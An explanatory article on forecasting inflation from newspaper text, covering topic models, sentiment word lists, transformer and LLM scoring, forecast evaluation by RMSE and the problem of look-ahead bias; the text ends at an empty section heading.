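# Forecasting inflation and other macroeconomic variables from newspaper text, and testing the forecasts against standard models

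## Why newspaper text might help to forecast inflation

Inflation is the rate at which prices in general rise. Central banks consider expected inflation a year or two ahead when they set interest rates, and unions and lenders have to build a guess about it into every contract. Forecasters mostly use hard data such as output, employment, interest rates and past inflation. In the last ten years or so, some economists have also tried newspaper text. They run a statistical model on a large archive of articles (the corpus) to find groups of words that tend to occur together. Each group is a topic, which a person labels from its words, for example as "health care" or "bond market". The economists then compute each topic's monthly share of the news and put these series into a forecasting model.

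In 2025 Hong, Jiang and colleagues reported that topics from over 880,000 *Wall Street Journal* articles forecast US inflation more accurately than the standard models they used as benchmarks. The advantage was especially clear in recessions. This seems odd at first, since much of what a business newspaper prints about the economy is already public elsewhere.

### How to score a forecast

The quantity to forecast is the percentage change in a consumer price index (CPI), which tracks the cost of a typical household's purchases, over the next h months. The number h is the horizon. If P is the index today and P(h) the index h months later, then

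inflation over h months = 100 × (P(h) − P) / P

An index that rises from 300 to 309 in a year gives inflation of 3% at h = 12. Some researchers use the difference in logarithms, which is almost the same for small changes, or scale the figure up to an annual rate.

A model with enough inputs can fit any past, so a good fit to old data proves little. Economists therefore test forecasts out-of-sample, on months that played no part in fitting the model. Larsen, Thorsrud and Zhulanova (2019), in *News-driven inflation expectations and information rigidities*, ran a test of the usual kind. They fitted a model on data for 1990 to 2000, forecast one period ahead, extended the fitting sample, and repeated this through the rest of their data, which end in 2016. Every round yields one error e, the actual figure minus the forecast. The root mean squared error (RMSE) sums up N of them:

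RMSE = √[(e₁² + e₂² + … + e_N²) / N]

Squaring the errors gives large misses extra weight. Four misses of one percentage point each have the same RMSE as three perfect forecasts and one miss of two points, so a few months with large misses can determine which model scores better over decades.

The relative RMSE is the RMSE of the news-based forecast divided by that of the benchmark, and anything below 1 favours the news. Other authors report the out-of-sample R-squared, the proportional cut in mean squared error:

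out-of-sample R² = 1 − (relative RMSE)²

A relative RMSE of 0.87 is a 13% reduction in RMSE, or a reduction of about 24% in mean squared error (1 − 0.87² ≈ 0.24). Because the same improvement looks larger in mean squared error, it is useful to check which measure a paper reports.

In the test by Larsen and colleagues, the news-based forecasts of CPI inflation had an RMSE of 1.2. The same method had an RMSE of 1.3 when it used FRED-MD, a public database of more than 100 monthly US indicators, and a well-known model that uses only inflation's own history had an RMSE of 1.9. The same news-based forecasts therefore reduced squared error by about 15% compared with the FRED-MD forecasts (a relative RMSE of 0.92) and by 60% compared with the model based on past inflation. Because both RMSEs are rounded to one decimal, the 15% could really be anywhere between roughly zero and 27%. The researchers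 also fitted their topic model on articles from the whole period, so the forecasts used some information from after the dates they were meant to be made.

### Speed and breadth

Newspapers come out daily, and no statistical office has to collect data first. Ellingsen, Larsen and Thorsrud (2020) begin their case for news with this point in *News media vs. FRED-MD for macroeconomic forecasting*. It is a good argument for gross domestic product (GDP), because the first official figure for a quarter appears only after the quarter has ended and is then revised for months. The argument is weaker for inflation, which is published sooner. The US CPI report for April 2021, for example, came out on 12 May. A two-week head start helps someone estimating inflation in the current month, but it helps very little in forecasting a year ahead.

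News also covers matters that statistics record badly or not at all, such as political conflict and uncertainty about policy. In *The Value of News*, Larsen and Thorsrud (2015) hypothesised that the more intensively a newspaper writes about a topic, the more likely that topic is to matter for the economy's future. They split 459,745 articles from the Norwegian business daily *Dagens Næringsliv* into 80 topics and found that a wide range of them improved predictions, above all of output but also of asset prices. The hypothesis depends heavily on editors' judgement of what matters. Not every topic is useful for forecasting (one of the 80 was sport), so the forecasting model itself has to select the useful ones. With dozens of candidates and only a few hundred months of data, it will sometimes pick a topic that fitted past data by chance.

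### What households know

Expectations of inflation matter because they can bring about some of what people expect. A worker who foresees higher prices asks for a higher wage, and a firm that foresees higher costs raises its prices early. Few people read statistical releases, though, so most of what a household knows about inflation has passed through the media. This is where Larsen and colleagues start. In their model journalists stand between the household and the economy, and the household revises its forecast each period by a simple rule:

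new forecast = old forecast + K × (news signal − old forecast)

The household gives the latest news a weight K between 0 and 1. At K = 1 it believes the news completely, and the lower K is, the more it keeps to its earlier view, which economists call information rigidity. In the model, K rises when coverage is persistent, with the same story running month after month, and falls when the signal is noisy.

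Nobody can observe K directly, but researchers can estimate it from households' forecasts. If households revise their forecasts upwards by too little, inflation will on average turn out higher than the new forecast, so their revisions predict their errors. The slope of that relation equals (1 − K)/K. Larsen and colleagues estimated a slope of 1.87 from the University of Michigan's monthly survey of consumers, which implies a K of about 0.35. When they added controls drawn from the whole of FRED-MD, the slope fell to 1.10 and the implied K rose to about 0.48. In both estimates, households give new information somewhat less than half the weight in their forecasts.

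The researchers then tested whether news topics could predict the inflation that households said they expected over the next year. From about 5 million Dow Jones articles they built 80 topic series and gave each a positive or negative sign according to whether its coverage was upbeat or gloomy. The LASSO, a form of regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful variables to zero, kept 11 of the 80. These explained 41% of the variation in households' expectations (an adjusted R-squared of 0.41), with health and the internet contributing most. The LASSO dropped a plain count of words beginning with "inflation".

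Adding roughly 130 hard indicators to the regression raised the adjusted R-squared to 0.61, and Larsen and colleagues took the modest rise as a sign that news carries information the indicators lack. But a forecaster already has the indicators and needs to know how much news adds to them, which the results for individual topics show more clearly. Six of the 11 topics were statistically significant in the news-only regression. Only three of those (health, the internet and aviation) stayed significant alongside the hard data, though fiscal policy and the White House became significant. The health topic's own contribution fell from 9% of the variation to 2%. The internet topic's match with the data may be accidental, because internet coverage very probably had long swings between 1990 and 2016, and two series with long swings can match by chance.

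The evidence moderately supported the model's more specific prediction, that persistent coverage makes households update faster. The estimated effect had the predicted sign with a probability of about 85%. When the researchers repeated the exercise with 100 sets of topics that the LASSO had not chosen, only about 6% reached a probability of 80% or more.

Professional forecasters offer a check on this explanation, because they follow the statistics for a living and should have little need of a newspaper. The news topics did not predict their expectations. In a revised version of December 2019, Larsen and colleagues added that news about health and politics mattered more for elderly respondents than for young ones, which also fits the explanation.

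The recession of 2007–2009 fits the expectations explanation much less well. The link between news topics and households' expectations broke down in those years, while news became better at predicting inflation itself. Larsen and colleagues suggest that the reporting was good but fewer people read it. The fall in newspaper circulation relative to trend was more than three times as large as in any other US recession since the 1940s. Readers may also have moved to free websites. If news predicted inflation best just when households had stopped responding to it, the forecasting gain must have come from something other than the effect of news on their expectations.

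### News that moves the economy

News might also help because it changes what people do. *Narrative Economics* (Shiller, 2017), the best-known statement of this idea, compares popular stories to infections. A story spreads while people pass it on faster than others lose interest, and it can alter spending and investment whether or not it is true. Shiller considers the depression of 1920–1921, the Great Depression and the recession of 2007–2009 as results of the popular narratives of their times. If that is right, a topic's rising share of newspaper text could be an early sign that a story is spreading. The historical cases cannot establish that narratives caused the slumps, because slumps also make people tell stories about them.

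The press writes more about inflation when inflation is high, which complicates all work on news and expectations. Binder, Frank and Ryngaert (2025), in *The Causal Effect of News on Inflation Expectations*, avoided this problem for US cable television by using only the extra coverage that follows CPI reports. The statistical office fixes the dates of these reports in advance, and nobody can foresee how far the reported figure will differ from the experts' forecast, so the extra coverage does not stem from viewers' own worries. Binder et al. estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in this coverage raised households' expected inflation by up to 0.13 percentage points, with the effect peaking on the fourth day and disappearing by day 11.

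Chahrour, Shapiro and Wilson (2024), in *News Selection and Household Inflation Expectations*, studied households that the Michigan survey interviewed twice, six months apart. Those who had heard news of higher prices raised their expectation of inflation over the next year by about 0.4 percentage points, while news of lower prices had no discernible effect. The paper's explanation is that people know inflation makes the news when it is a problem, so the decision to cover it is itself a signal, even when the report is of falling inflation. By the paper's rough calculation, media coverage could explain between 5% and 21% of the rise in households' inflation expectations during the Covid years.

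So news moves expectations, by modest amounts and perhaps briefly. Neither study tests whether it moves them enough to affect prices months later. Analysts at the European Central Bank (ECB), quoted in Eunews (2025), say only that attention to inflation can affect expectations and how much shocks feed through to prices.

### The case against

Journalists spend much of their time reporting figures that forecasters already have. Stories about unemployment usually follow an unemployment report, and stories about the bond market follow a move in bond prices. On this view, a data series built from news text is a less precise version of those figures, and any improvement over a benchmark forecast shows only that the benchmark left them out.

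There is good evidence that news coverage overlaps with existing economic data. The ECB's *Monitoring attention to inflation in the news* (2025) describes an index of the share of newspaper articles containing inflation-related keywords. The index has a correlation of 0.85 with inflation, so current inflation accounts for about 72% of its variance (0.85 squared). Ellingsen and colleagues found that their topics correlated most strongly with labour-market, housing and stock-market data. Binder and colleagues report that, on cable television in 2024, 20% of a month's inflation coverage fell on the day of a CPI release or the day after, though those days make up under 7% of the calendar. From 2016 to 2020, the release days drew no more than a proportionate share of coverage. Larsen and colleagues concede that many articles just report on hard indicators.

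The objection applies most strongly to keyword counts. A count of the word "inflation" will follow inflation almost by construction, whereas a topic such as health care or aviation has no obvious counterpart in the official statistics. Reverse causality is a problem for measuring the media's influence, but it matters less for forecasting, because a series that only reflects the economy is still useful if it does so early or captures something the other inputs miss. The text-based forecast still has to beat a model that uses the same public data and market prices, and beating a model that uses only past inflation does not show that it can.

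### Two meanings of "narrative"

Many of these authors say they forecast with "narratives", a word that has two quite different meanings. In most forecasting studies, including those by Hong and colleagues and by Ellingsen and colleagues, narratives are in practice topics, and the data are topic shares over time.

In the stricter sense, a narrative is a causal account of why something happened. In *Narratives about the Macroeconomy*, Andre, Haaland and colleagues (2026) asked more than 10,000 US households and 100 academic economists to explain the inflation of 2021–2022 in their own words, and drew each answer as a graph with arrows from causes to effects. In one graph, the energy crisis disrupts supply chains, and the disruption raises prices. They point out that topic models cannot detect such chains. The sentences "loose monetary policy caused inflation" and "inflation forced the central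 bank to tighten monetary policy" share most of their vocabulary, so a topic model would group them together even though the causation runs in opposite directions.

People's beliefs about what causes inflation affect how much inflation they expect. In one experiment, Andre and colleagues told some respondents that pent-up demand after the pandemic explained inflation and told others that the energy crisis did. The first group then expected significantly lower inflation over the next 12 months than the second. In another experiment, a forecast of higher government spending raised expected inflation only among people who had first read that government spending was to blame for inflation.

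Software can extract causal accounts of inflation from newspapers. Trebbi (2025), in *Inflation narratives and expectations*, used an algorithm to find statements of cause and effect and sorted the stated causes of inflation into demand and supply. The gap between households' and experts' expectations widened when general and specialised newspapers differed more in their emphasis on the two. The paper explains expectations but does not forecast inflation. Forecasting studies rely almost entirely on topic shares, which measure how much newspapers write about a subject but not the causes they describe.

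## Turning a newspaper archive into monthly series

A topic share depends on many small decisions, beginning with the choice of newspapers. Thorsrud (2016), in *Words are the new numbers*, used Norway's largest business daily and noted that the choice is easy in a small country, which has only one or two such papers. Ellingsen and colleagues used all 22.5 million articles in the Dow Jones Newswires archive from January 1985 to April 2020. Kalamara, Turrell and colleagues (2019), in *Making text count*, cared more about what British consumers read than what investors read, so they used the *Guardian*, the *Daily Mail* and the *Daily Mirror*. The *Guardian* supplied 54.5% of the articles, so a plain average over all of them would mostly reflect that paper, although it sold only about a ninth as many copies as the *Mail*. The *Mirror*'s articles begin in March 1995, five years after the others.

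Most researchers then filter by subject. Shapiro, Sudhof and Wilson (2020), in *Measuring News Sentiment*, kept 238,685 articles from 16 US newspapers between 1980 and 2015. Each article had to have database tags for both the United States and the economy, at least 200 words, and a word such as "said" or "reported". Articles that quote people probably carry more emotion, so the last requirement makes sense for measuring tone, but it has no obvious merit for measuring topics.

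Archives also contain many copies of the same story, and each copy would count as new coverage. Kalamara and colleagues removed updates of earlier articles, then exact copies, and then any remaining duplicates that a text-matching program found. This left 489,248 articles.

Ellingsen and colleagues next reduced the vocabulary, which began at over 1.5 million distinct terms. They removed "stop words" such as "the" and "is", and cut the other words down to their stems, so that "effective" became "effect". They then scored each stem by tf-idf, which is high for stems that occur often in some articles and low for stems that occur in nearly all of them. They kept the 160,000 stems with the highest scores. Each article is now a list of word counts that doesn't record word order, so a topic model cannot distinguish a cause from an effect.

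### Latent Dirichlet allocation

Most topic series in this literature come from latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a statistical model built on a deliberately false account of how people write. The researcher fixes the number of topics, K. Each topic is a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary. In Ellingsen and colleagues' petroleum topic, for example, the stem "oil" has a probability of 0.096 and "natur" (from "natural") one of 0.038. The model then imagines that every article came about like this:

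1. Draw the article's topic shares, say 60% petroleum and 40% currencies.
2. For each word in the article, draw a topic according to those shares.
3. Draw the word itself from that topic's list of probabilities.

Write θ(m,k) for the share of topic k in article m, and φ(k,w) for the probability of word w in topic k. The chance that any given word in article m is w is then

P(w in m) = θ(m,1) × φ(1,w) + θ(m,2) × φ(2,w) + … + θ(m,K) × φ(K,w)

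If "oil" never occurs in the currencies topic, it should make up about 6% (0.60 × 0.096) of the words in the article above.

No journalist works this way, but the story is useful in reverse. The computer has only the words, and it searches for the θs and φs that would make those words likely. Thorsrud used a method called Gibbs sampling. It starts by assigning every word in the corpus to a topic at random. It then goes through the words one at a time and draws a new topic for each, with a probability proportional to

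(how common the topic is in the rest of the article) × (how common the word is in the rest of the topic)

The first factor favours assigning the words of one article to the same few topics, and the second favours assigning all occurrences of a word to the same topic. After many rounds (Thorsrud ran 7,500), words that often appear in the same articles end up in the same topic. The algorithm does this without any information about what the words mean or that the topics will be used to forecast inflation.

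The result is two sets of distributions: words in topics, which a person reads in order to label the topics, and topics in articles, which become the data. The name "Dirichlet" refers to the probability distribution from which the model draws both. It has a setting, α, that governs how evenly an article spreads over the topics before the computer has seen any words. In the usual estimate,

share of topic k = (words assigned to k + α) / (all words in the article + K × α)

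Ellingsen and colleagues set α to 50/K, which has the same effect as adding 50 imaginary words to every article, spread evenly over the topics. With 80 topics, a 1,000-word article entirely about petroleum gets a petroleum share of 0.95, while a 100-word one gets 0.67. Short articles are therefore pulled more strongly towards an equal share for every topic, which probably matters for a newswire because it carries many of them.

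The equation for P(w in m) has a similar form to a factor model, which also describes each observed variable as a weighted sum of a few hidden ones. Forecasters have long used factor models to compress a hundred indicators into a handful of common factors. In LDA, the hidden variables are shares, so they cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the observations are word counts. A topic is usually easier to interpret than a factor because it comes with a list of its most common words.

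### How many topics, and what to call them

The researcher chooses the number of topics. Thorsrud used 80 for the Norwegian paper because that number fitted the text better than smaller ones did. Ellingsen and colleagues also used 80 for their American corpus, partly for the same reason and partly from experience. They found that with far fewer topics, each one becomes too general to interpret, and with many more, each one starts to describe a single event. A topic like that helps a forecaster only if the event recurs. When they repeated their tests with 40 and 120 topics, 80 did marginally better but the main conclusions stayed the same. This is reassuring, but the check covers only one corpus and one set of forecasts.

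The right name for a topic is often obvious, as when its top stems are "health", "care", "medic" and "center". Other names in Ellingsen and colleagues' list seem to fit their stems only loosely. The top stem in "Italy" is "american", with a probability of 0.15, compared with 0.042 for "lire". In "Scandinavia", the stems for "significant", "headquarters", "figure" and "history" all rank above "kronor". The top stems in "Yield" are "na", "contact", "form", "issuer" and "symbol", which look more like a bulletin template than a subject. Thorsrud labelled some topics "Unknown", which seems more honest.

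A bad topic label can seriously mislead readers about the explanation for a forecast, though it doesn't affect the forecast itself, because the model uses only the numbers. When a study reports that news about some subject predicted inflation, readers should check the topic's word list before trusting that the topic is really about that subject.

Topics are also unstable. A researcher who adds a new year of articles and runs the model again may find that an old topic has split, merged with another or disappeared, so that "topic 7" is not the same series in both runs. Kalamara and colleagues excluded topic models from their comparison largely because they are unstable and take too much computing to re-estimate every month. Ellingsen and colleagues instead fitted the topics once on early articles and kept them fixed, which also keeps later information out of the forecasts. But fixed topics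 become outdated as vocabulary changes. Their "France" topic depends on the word "franc", and their "Germany" topic on "mark". The euro had replaced both currencies by 2002, so these two series very probably fell around then for reasons unrelated to how much Dow Jones wrote about France and Germany.

### From articles to months

Suppose a newspaper prints three articles on Monday, and the model gives them oil shares of 0.60, 0.10 and 0.20. Monday's oil share is

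(0.60 + 0.10 + 0.20) / 3 = 0.30

If Tuesday's share is 0.10, and the month consists of only these two days, the month's share is (0.30 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.20. The last step is to standardise, so that large and small topics are on the same scale. If oil's monthly share has averaged 0.15 with a standard deviation of 0.025, the figure for this month is

(0.20 − 0.15) / 0.025 = 2

or two standard deviations more oil news than usual.

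Ellingsen and colleagues averaged by day in this way, which gives a quiet day the same weight as a busy one. If Tuesday's paper had contained 27 articles, an average over all 30 articles would have given 0.12, below the usual level. Neither method is wrong, but they can give different answers in exactly the months when a lot is happening.

Because the shares add up to one, a topic's share can also fall just because coverage of other topics grows. If a war fills half the paper, the oil share drops even if the paper prints as many articles about oil as before. Partly for reasons like this, monthly news series are jumpy. Ellingsen and colleagues found that theirs had far more extreme values than the FRED-MD indicators and were much less persistent from month to month. Thorsrud, who worked with daily data, averaged each series over the previous 60 days and removed its long-run trend.

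### Counting words chosen in advance

The older approach, which needs no topic model, is to choose some words and count them, or to count the articles that satisfy a rule. One uncertainty index that Kalamara and colleagues tested counts an article if it contains both a word for uncertainty and a word for the economy. Anyone can check such an index, it takes almost no computation, and because the rule is fixed, past figures do not change when new text arrives. Ellingsen and colleagues accept that the approach works well when one knows exactly what to look for. That is difficult for inflation, because the words that matter in a year of oil shocks differ from those that matter in a year of supply chain disruptions, and a list drawn up afterwards benefits from hindsight.

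Kalamara and colleagues' own method turns each of a large number of terms into a separate monthly series, rather than choosing a short list, and uses a learning algorithm to find which ones predict the target. LDA sorts the text without using the forecast target, whereas this method selects terms that help predict it, so it could pick up a rare but informative phrase that LDA would bury in a broad topic. But their newspapers cover only about 350 months, so chance matches are much more likely than with 80 topics, and the results depend heavily on how strictly the algorithm penalises extra terms. It is also hard to explain to a central banker why the forecast changed.

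### Scoring the tone

Topic shares measure how much a newspaper writes about jobs, but not whether the news is good. The simplest sentiment score for an article is the proportion of positive words minus the proportion of negative words. Shapiro and colleagues used this score to compare three existing word lists, one for general English, one from company reports and one from online reviews. All three together covered only 9.1% of the words in their articles. A word's sentiment can also depend on the type of text. For example, "liability" is negative in ordinary speech but neutral in accounts.

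They therefore built a list of their own. An existing program labelled every sentence in the corpus as positive, neutral or negative, and each word then received the score

score(w) = log [P(w in positive sentences) / P(w in negative sentences)]

A word that is equally common in both kinds of sentence scores zero. The method scores every word in the corpus, but because the labels come from another program, the new list contains some of that program's mistakes. To handle negation, the researchers reversed a word's score if a term such as "not" appeared in the three words before it.

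To compare the methods, the study had 15 research assistants rate 800 of the articles on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive. The general English list had a rank correlation of 0.27 with their ratings, and the other two existing lists about 0.44 each. Combining those two with the new list and the negation rule worked best, at 0.49, but this was not statistically significantly better than the same combination without the new list. Domain knowledge therefore helped, but the new list may have added little.

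The negation rule cannot account for words that are good or bad news depending on what they describe. "Lower inflation" is usually good news and "lower growth" is bad, but a word list has one score for "lower". Shapiro and colleagues give the example of an article that called a "drop in mortgage rates" a welcome change, where "drop" lowered the article's score. *Forecasting with Economic News* (2022) tries to fix part of this problem. It takes scores from a list of 3,181 terms, which 15 people rated between −1 and 1, and uses the grammar of each sentence to find the terms that describe a chosen subject. If the subject is said to "carry the brunt" of something, "carry" scores 0 and "brunt" scores −0.125, and the method ignores words in the sentence that concern something else.

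Shapiro and colleagues also dealt with the changing mix of newspapers, which affects every method. Suppose one paper is always gloomier than the rest. If it joins the archive halfway through, average sentiment falls although no journalist has changed their tone. They therefore estimated

article's score = effect of the month + effect of the newspaper and article type + error

and used the month effects as the index. Article type here means editorial or ordinary report. This removes permanent differences between papers, but it cannot remove a change within one paper, such as a new editor or the closure of a business section.

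The resulting index has a correlation of 0.58 with the University of Michigan's consumer sentiment survey over the whole period and 0.74 after 2005, which shows that it is more than noise. *Stable Sentiment and Persistent Dynamics in U.S. Economic News over 45 Years* (2026), which analyses a longer version of the index, treats it only as a measure of tone in economic news, and the correlation with the survey does not make it a measure of the public mood.

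Sentiment can also be combined with topics. For each topic and day, Thorsrud found the article that the topic described best, computed its tone, and multiplied the topic's share for the day by that tone. In the example above, Monday's tone for oil would come from the article with an oil share of 0.60. If 2% of its words were positive and 5% negative, the tone would be −0.03 and Monday's adjusted oil series would be 0.30 × −0.03 = −0.009. Good and bad oil news then move the series in opposite directions. But the sign for the whole day depends on one article and, in Thorsrud's case, on 79 Norwegian words translated from a Harvard dictionary. Heavy coverage in a neutral tone also gets the same score as no coverage. When Ellingsen and colleagues tried the adjustment, it did not improve their forecasts.

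### Language models and human readers

A transformer is a kind of neural network that represents each word based on the words around it, so it can in principle tell "lower inflation" from "lower growth". The fullest comparison of transformers with word lists is *Measuring Sentiment News with Transformer-Based Language Models* (Mavillonio, Borgioli and colleagues, 2026), which the ECB published in September. It uses FinBERT, a transformer trained on financial text, to classify every sentence in 143,755 English-language finance articles from 2025, each longer than 300 words. The average article had 49 sentences, of which FinBERT classified 37 as neutral, 6 as positive and 5 as negative.

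There is more than one way to turn these counts into a score. The basic one is

(positive − negative) / all sentences

and another leaves the neutral sentences out of the denominator. For an article with one positive sentence and 20 neutral ones, the basic score is 0.05 and the other is 1. The choice mattered less than one might expect once the researchers had averaged over each day's articles. Their six versions of the daily index had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. Two indices made from word lists had an average correlation of about 0.77 with the transformer ones.

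To find out which scores were closer to what people perceive, the researchers paid 444 native English speakers in Britain and the United States to read four articles each and rate them from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). This gave about three ratings for each of 588 articles. Participants also guessed how most others would rate the article and earned a bonus of 10 pence if they came within one point. The paper reports close agreement, with every rating less than one point from the average for its article, but that average includes the rating itself, which makes agreement look closer than it is. Participants earned only about half of the possible bonus, which suggests they often misjudged what others would think, although they also lost the bonus if they left the survey page.

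| Measure | Correlation with readers | R², all 588 articles | R², later articles held back | Correctly classified, all articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinBERT, basic score | about 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.63 | 66% |
| Word list, method of Shapiro and colleagues | about 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.30 | 39% |
| Word list, Economic Lexicon | about 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 39% |

(R² is the share of the variation in readers' ratings that the score accounts for.)

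The wide gap in the last column, which the paper emphasises, is mostly an artefact of how articles were sorted into classes. Mavillonio and colleagues called a score above 0.33 positive, one below −0.33 negative and anything between neutral. Scores from word lists are usually tiny, because most words in an article are on no list or have scores near zero. Across all 143,755 articles, the score from the Economic Lexicon never went above 0.25 or below −0.18, so it would have classified every article as neutral. A lower cut-off would have made the comparison fairer. Shapiro and colleagues had avoided the problem by matching the size of each class to the proportions in the human ratings.

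The transformer has a small advantage in the correlations, which do not depend on the cut-off, and a much larger one in the results for later articles. I would put some weight on those results, but it is odd that the figure for a regression on a single word-list score falls from 0.52 to 0.30 while the transformer's rises. This may be partly due to which articles happened to be in a small test set.

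Even a perfect match with human readers would not show that a measure can forecast anything. In both studies, the raters were told to judge the tone of the language and ignore the economic substance. Shapiro and colleagues told theirs that an article about a sharp rise in inflation could count as positive if its writer welcomed the rise. An inflation forecaster needs to know about the rise regardless of how the writer felt about it.

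Averaging also makes accuracy on single articles less important. If a method's errors are independent from one article to the next, the typical error in an average of n articles shrinks by a factor of √n. The ECB study has about 12,000 articles a month, so random errors shrink by a factor of about 110 and hardly matter. The harmful errors are those that recur, as when a word list scores "lower inflation" as bad news throughout a year of falling inflation. A test on 588 separate articles does not distinguish well between random and recurring errors.

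Inflation poses a further difficulty because it has no fixed relationship to the tone of the news. Economic news was gloomy both in early 2009, when inflation was falling sharply, and in 2022, when it was the highest in forty years. Mavillonio and colleagues leave forecasting to future work.

With large language models (LLMs) that follow written instructions, a researcher can describe the task in plain English and needs few labelled examples or none. But the scores may not match what the researcher means by "sentiment", and a small change in the wording of the request can change them. Schmidt, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Economic Narratives in Large Text Corpora*, add that companies withdraw old models, after which nobody can reproduce the series.

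### Extracting causes

LLMs also make it practical to collect narratives in the stricter sense of causal claims, such as "inflation rose because of energy". Schmidt and colleagues took short excerpts about inflation from the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* and used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to rewrite each causal claim in the form "A causes B". The model first picked out the relevant passage, then isolated two linked events, stated the link, replaced pronouns with names and tidied the grammar. For example, a sentence about the Federal Reserve raising rates in the hope of easing inflation became "The Fed raising short-term rates causes easing inflationary pressures".

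Three experts coded 100 excerpts by hand and agreed on 291 causal claims. On the 80 excerpts reserved for the test, GPT-4o made 1.25 major errors per excerpt, more than twice as many as any of the experts working alone. It found about as many claims as they did on average, but it invented claims in excerpts that had few, including at least one in each of the four that had none, and merged separate claims in excerpts that had many. A monthly count from such a model would therefore understate the difference between months when newspapers argue about the causes of inflation and months when they only report it. Newer models may well do better.

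Heddaya, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Century of Inflation Narratives*, attempted an easier task and got better results. They trained a small open model on about 2,100 labelled sentences to recognise eight causes and eleven effects of inflation, then applied it to 4.2 million newspaper sentences from 1923 to 2025. On recent text, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.87 out of 1 for detecting that a sentence contains a causal account and 0.71 for identifying the right one. On older text the scores fell to 0.78 and 0.62, so part of any long-run change in the series could come from the model's lower accuracy on older text.

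Their results also show how inaccurate keyword counts are. About 54.5% of the sentences that mention inflation give no cause or effect. For each kind of account, of the sentences that either the model or a matching keyword list picked out, the share that both picked ranged from 45% for interest rates to 6% for international trade. The model does not record direction, however, so it puts a sentence that attributes inflation to government spending in the same category as one that attributes lower inflation to spending cuts.

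Turning such labels into a time series is simple. Fonseca, Martorana and colleagues (2026), in *Inflation narratives and risk premia*, applied Trebbi's algorithm to the *Financial Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* from 2005 to 2024 and computed

NetDemand = articles that blame demand − articles that blame supply

A month with 30 articles of the first kind and 50 of the second scores −20. The score is a difference between counts, so a month with 300 and 500 would score −200, although the balance of opinion is the same. The series therefore reflects both what journalists think caused inflation and how much they write about it. Fonseca and colleagues use it to explain the extra return that investors demand for bearing inflation risk, and leave open whether it would help to forecast inflation.

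## Keeping later information out of the test

Economists test forecasting methods on past months because waiting for enough new data could take decades. These out-of-sample tests are reliable only to the extent that each forecast uses no information from after its date. If later information gets in, the measured error will usually be lower than a real forecaster could have achieved, and readers can't detect this from the error figure alone. Economists call this problem look-ahead bias.

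Even a small leak of later information can matter when the gain in accuracy is small. Larsen and colleagues fitted their topics to the whole archive, and the RMSE of their inflation forecasts was only about 8% lower than that of the FRED-MD forecasts. It is hard to say how much of that gain came from later articles.

The simplest way for later information to leak into the test is through a mistake in the dates. Suppose a forecaster at the end of January 2008 wants to predict inflation over the next twelve months. The model learns from past pairs, each consisting of one month's news and inflation over the following twelve months. The latest published CPI is for December 2007, so the last complete pair starts in December 2006. A program with a dating mistake might also use the news of December 2007, paired with inflation through December 2008. The model would then be trained on the collapse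 in inflation that it is supposed to predict.

Researchers can also leak later information into a model when they choose its settings. Someone who tries 40, 80 and 120 topics and reports whichever had the lowest test error has used the test data to choose the model. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, a study of central-bank text, mostly avoided this by choosing their settings on data from 2006–2011 and testing on data from 2012 onward. They admit that they had already seen how two rejected settings performed in the test period.

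### Leaks in the text

When a topic model is fitted on the whole archive, later articles affect which words it groups together, even though it uses no inflation data. After 2007, newspapers often printed "mortgage", "default" and "bank" in the same article, so a model fitted on those years may well group them into one topic. The topic's share in 2006 will then reflect the few articles from that year that combined the three words. A model fitted in 2006 might have split the words between housing and banking topics, so the test in effect gives the forecaster a crisis indicator built from later coverage of the crisis.

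The choice of vocabulary can also let later information into the test. Researchers usually drop words that are very rare in the archive, and Kalamara and colleagues point out that "sub-prime" could pass this filter if it were applied to the whole archive, but would be far less likely to pass if it were applied only to text from before 2007. Tracking the word gives a series that is nearly flat for years and jumps just as the economy turns. Word lists written by hand have the same problem. A list that includes "dodd-frank", the name of the American banking law of 2010, will be good at detecting the events around that law, but nobody could have known to include the term beforehand.

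Averages over all dates are a less obvious problem. In the earlier example, an oil share of 0.20 was two standard deviations above its mean of 0.15. If that mean includes ten later years of heavy oil coverage, the mean at the time might have been 0.12 and the standard deviation 0.02, which gives

(0.20 − 0.12) / 0.02 = 4

Rescaling a series with numbers calculated from the whole period doesn't change the forecasts of an ordinary regression, because subtracting one fixed number from every month and dividing by another changes only the coefficients. It matters for the LASSO, whose penalty depends on the scale of each series. Removing a long-run trend estimated from the whole period is riskier, because the slope of the trend line depends on the series' later values.

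Inverse document frequency, the part of tf-idf that reduces the weight of common words, has a similar weakness. If a word becomes common in 2008, counting across the whole archive lowers its weight in 1995 too. Kalamara and colleagues use two fixes that take almost no extra work. They count only articles from the same day, and they compute means and standard deviations from data up to the forecast date.

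Topics and vocabulary are harder to repair. The easiest remedy is to freeze them. Adämmer, Prüser and Schüssler (2023), in *Forecasting Macroeconomic Tail Risk in Real Time*, took articles from the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* up to August 1999, kept the 10,000 most relevant terms, fitted 80 topics and applied the same model to every later month up to December 2021. Ellingsen and colleagues froze their topics in much the same way. A frozen model becomes outdated, however. "Covid" cannot be among the 10,000 terms, so an article about the pandemic gets its topic shares from whatever older words it contains. Later information can also enter through parts of the method that aren't frozen. Adämmer and colleagues scored tone with a word list published more than twenty years after their first forecast date, although general words for good and bad probably introduce little hindsight.

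Refitting the topic model at every forecast date keeps it current but requires many fits. The test by Adämmer and colleagues covers 269 months, so it would have needed 269 fits, or about two dozen if the model were refitted once a year. Topics also change between fits, but this is less serious for the forecast than it sounds. At each date the researcher can recompute the whole history of topic shares with the newest model and re-estimate the regression, without matching old topics to new ones. Matching is needed only to explain which topics mattered over time, and it may fail. Kalamara and colleagues note that even topic models designed to evolve do not guarantee that the same topics reappear.

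The remaining option is to take the vocabulary from outside the newspapers, as Kalamara and colleagues did. The word list then doesn't depend on the archive, but it can still bring in later information if it was compiled after the period being forecast. For example, an economics glossary printed in 2019 will contain "quantitative easing", which very probably wouldn't appear in one from 1995.

Freezing the model seems the best default for a published test. A working forecaster would have refitted it now and then, so a frozen model probably understates how much the text could have improved the forecasts. Any gain found with a frozen model is therefore more credible.

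### Leaks in the economic data

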